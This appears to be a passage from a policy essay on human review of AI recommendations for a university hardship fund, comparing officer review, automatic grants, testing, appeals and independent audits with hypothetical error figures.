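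The comparison should include officers working without AI, who also make mistakes. Hardoon (2026), in *The 'human exception' in AI governance*, wants organisations to judge people and AI by the same measurable standards, including real-time monitoring of human fatigue. The university could get most of the benefit less intrusively by having officers and the software assess the same set of old applications.

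### What accuracy leaves out

A student who has left a violent partner may still share a bank account with them. The software may then recommend refusal because it has correctly read the partner's salary and applied the income limit. An officer should be able to make an exception.

Green describes this as a permanent tension for teachers, welfare officers and others who apply public rules to individuals, because they must treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances. A current language model might well notice the student's situation if she mentioned it in her application. But an exception means the university treats her differently from other students with the same income on paper, and someone with authority over the fund should make that choice and answer for it.

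A hearing has value even when it doesn't change the outcome, because the student can tell their side to someone who has to listen. Many people also find it degrading for a machine to decide whether they can pay their rent. These are good reasons for a person to decide the unusual cases and talk to the people facing refusal. They are much weaker reasons for an officer to silently check recommendations, because a student isn't treated with any more dignity when someone spends ten seconds signing off on the decision.

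Surveys of what people want have mixed results. Green cites studies in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and found being evaluated by algorithms dehumanising. In one of these studies, Min Kyung Lee (2018) found this difference for hiring and work evaluation but not for assigning work or scheduling. In an experiment in Japan, Naoko Aoki (2021) found that people trusted AI in nursing care planning more when told that humans remained in the loop. But Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) found that students at a German university rated algorithmic admissions as fairer than human admissions.

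Most of these participants judged imagined decisions and had nothing at stake. The Japanese result suggests that a nominal reviewer could reassure the public as much as a real one, which is the false comfort Green objects to. The hardship fund could ask its own applicants a more specific question, such as whether they would rather have an automatic grant tomorrow or an officer's decision in two weeks.

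### Comparing safeguards for the hardship fund

The fund again has 10,000 applications, with 7,000 recommended grants and 3,000 recommended refusals. In this hypothetical case, 500 of the refusals and none of the grants are wrong. Officers catch 60 per cent of the errors and overturn 2 per cent of the correct recommendations, and testing before launch could remove 400 of the 500 errors. The table shows how many students the fund would wrongly refuse each year.

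| Arrangement | Software as supplied | After testing and repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No human review | 500 | 100 |
| Officers review every recommendation | 340 | 188 |
| Grants take effect automatically, officers review refusals | 200 | 40 |
| The same, but students see the figures first and half of the wrong ones get corrected | 100 | 20 |

After the repair, reviewing every case is worse than reviewing none, because officers wrongly overturn 148 grants and miss 40 wrong refusals. These figures are simplified. In practice, testing removes the common errors first, and officers would probably catch fewer of those that remain.

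Testing a system before deployment does the most good for the least work, but it often misses rare errors. A test on 300 old applications has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case of an error that affects 1 in 100 applications. For an error that affects 1 in 1,000, or ten students a year, the chance is 26 per cent.

The third row combines automatic grants with the rule from *AllotNet* that software may queue a case for a person but may not reject anyone by itself. Officers would have 30 minutes for each of the 12 refusals the software recommends per day. The fund would have to treat a partial grant as a refusal, and in the EU it would need a legal basis for the automatic grants. It would also pay every undeserved grant the software recommended, and some students would learn which phrases get money.

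The rule protects people only while there is enough money. If the fund can afford 6,000 grants, students at the bottom of the queue get nothing even though the software never refused them. *AllotNet* cites an aid programme in Togo that used phone data to find the poorest households. The programme's ranking missed 53 per cent of eligible households in the rural evaluation. The government's geographic alternatives would have missed 55 to 67 per cent, so a flawed ranking may still be the best option available.

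Appeals correct few errors if they are the main safeguard. If 5 per cent of wrongly refused students appeal, only ten of the 200 in the third row will do so. If the fund shows students the figures before it decides, it reaches many more of them and gives everyone facing refusal a form of hearing. The assumption that half of the errors get corrected is a guess. Students who are ill or frightened may not reply, so someone should phone those who don't before the fund refuses them.

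Audits find errors that begin after launch. Suppose an update introduces a mistake that affects 100 students a year, all of them recommended for refusal. If an auditor decides two of the day's 12 recommended refusals from scratch, the audit reaches the first affected student after 15 working days on average, by which time the mistake has affected about six students. If the two files are drawn from all 40 of the day's files instead, this takes about 50 working days, and about 20 students are affected. Auditing a few grants would also show how much money goes to students who don't qualify.

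The auditors can also be careless, or reluctant to embarrass a colleague. The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory. People can reasonably trust a government because it has elections, courts and limited powers in case officials turn out to be incompetent or dishonest. Laux applies six principles to human oversight of AI: justification, limited terms, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability through courts and appeals, and transparency. They cover both the people who can change a decision before it takes effect and those who check it afterwards.

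At the fund, the auditors would report to someone other than the head of student support, serve for perhaps two years and publish the officers' catch rate. Laux expects these principles to improve people's incentives more reliably than their competence. For example, an auditor who rotates out after two years takes their experience of the software with them. Independence achieves little if the auditors can only write reports, so they should also be able to switch off the software's recommendations.
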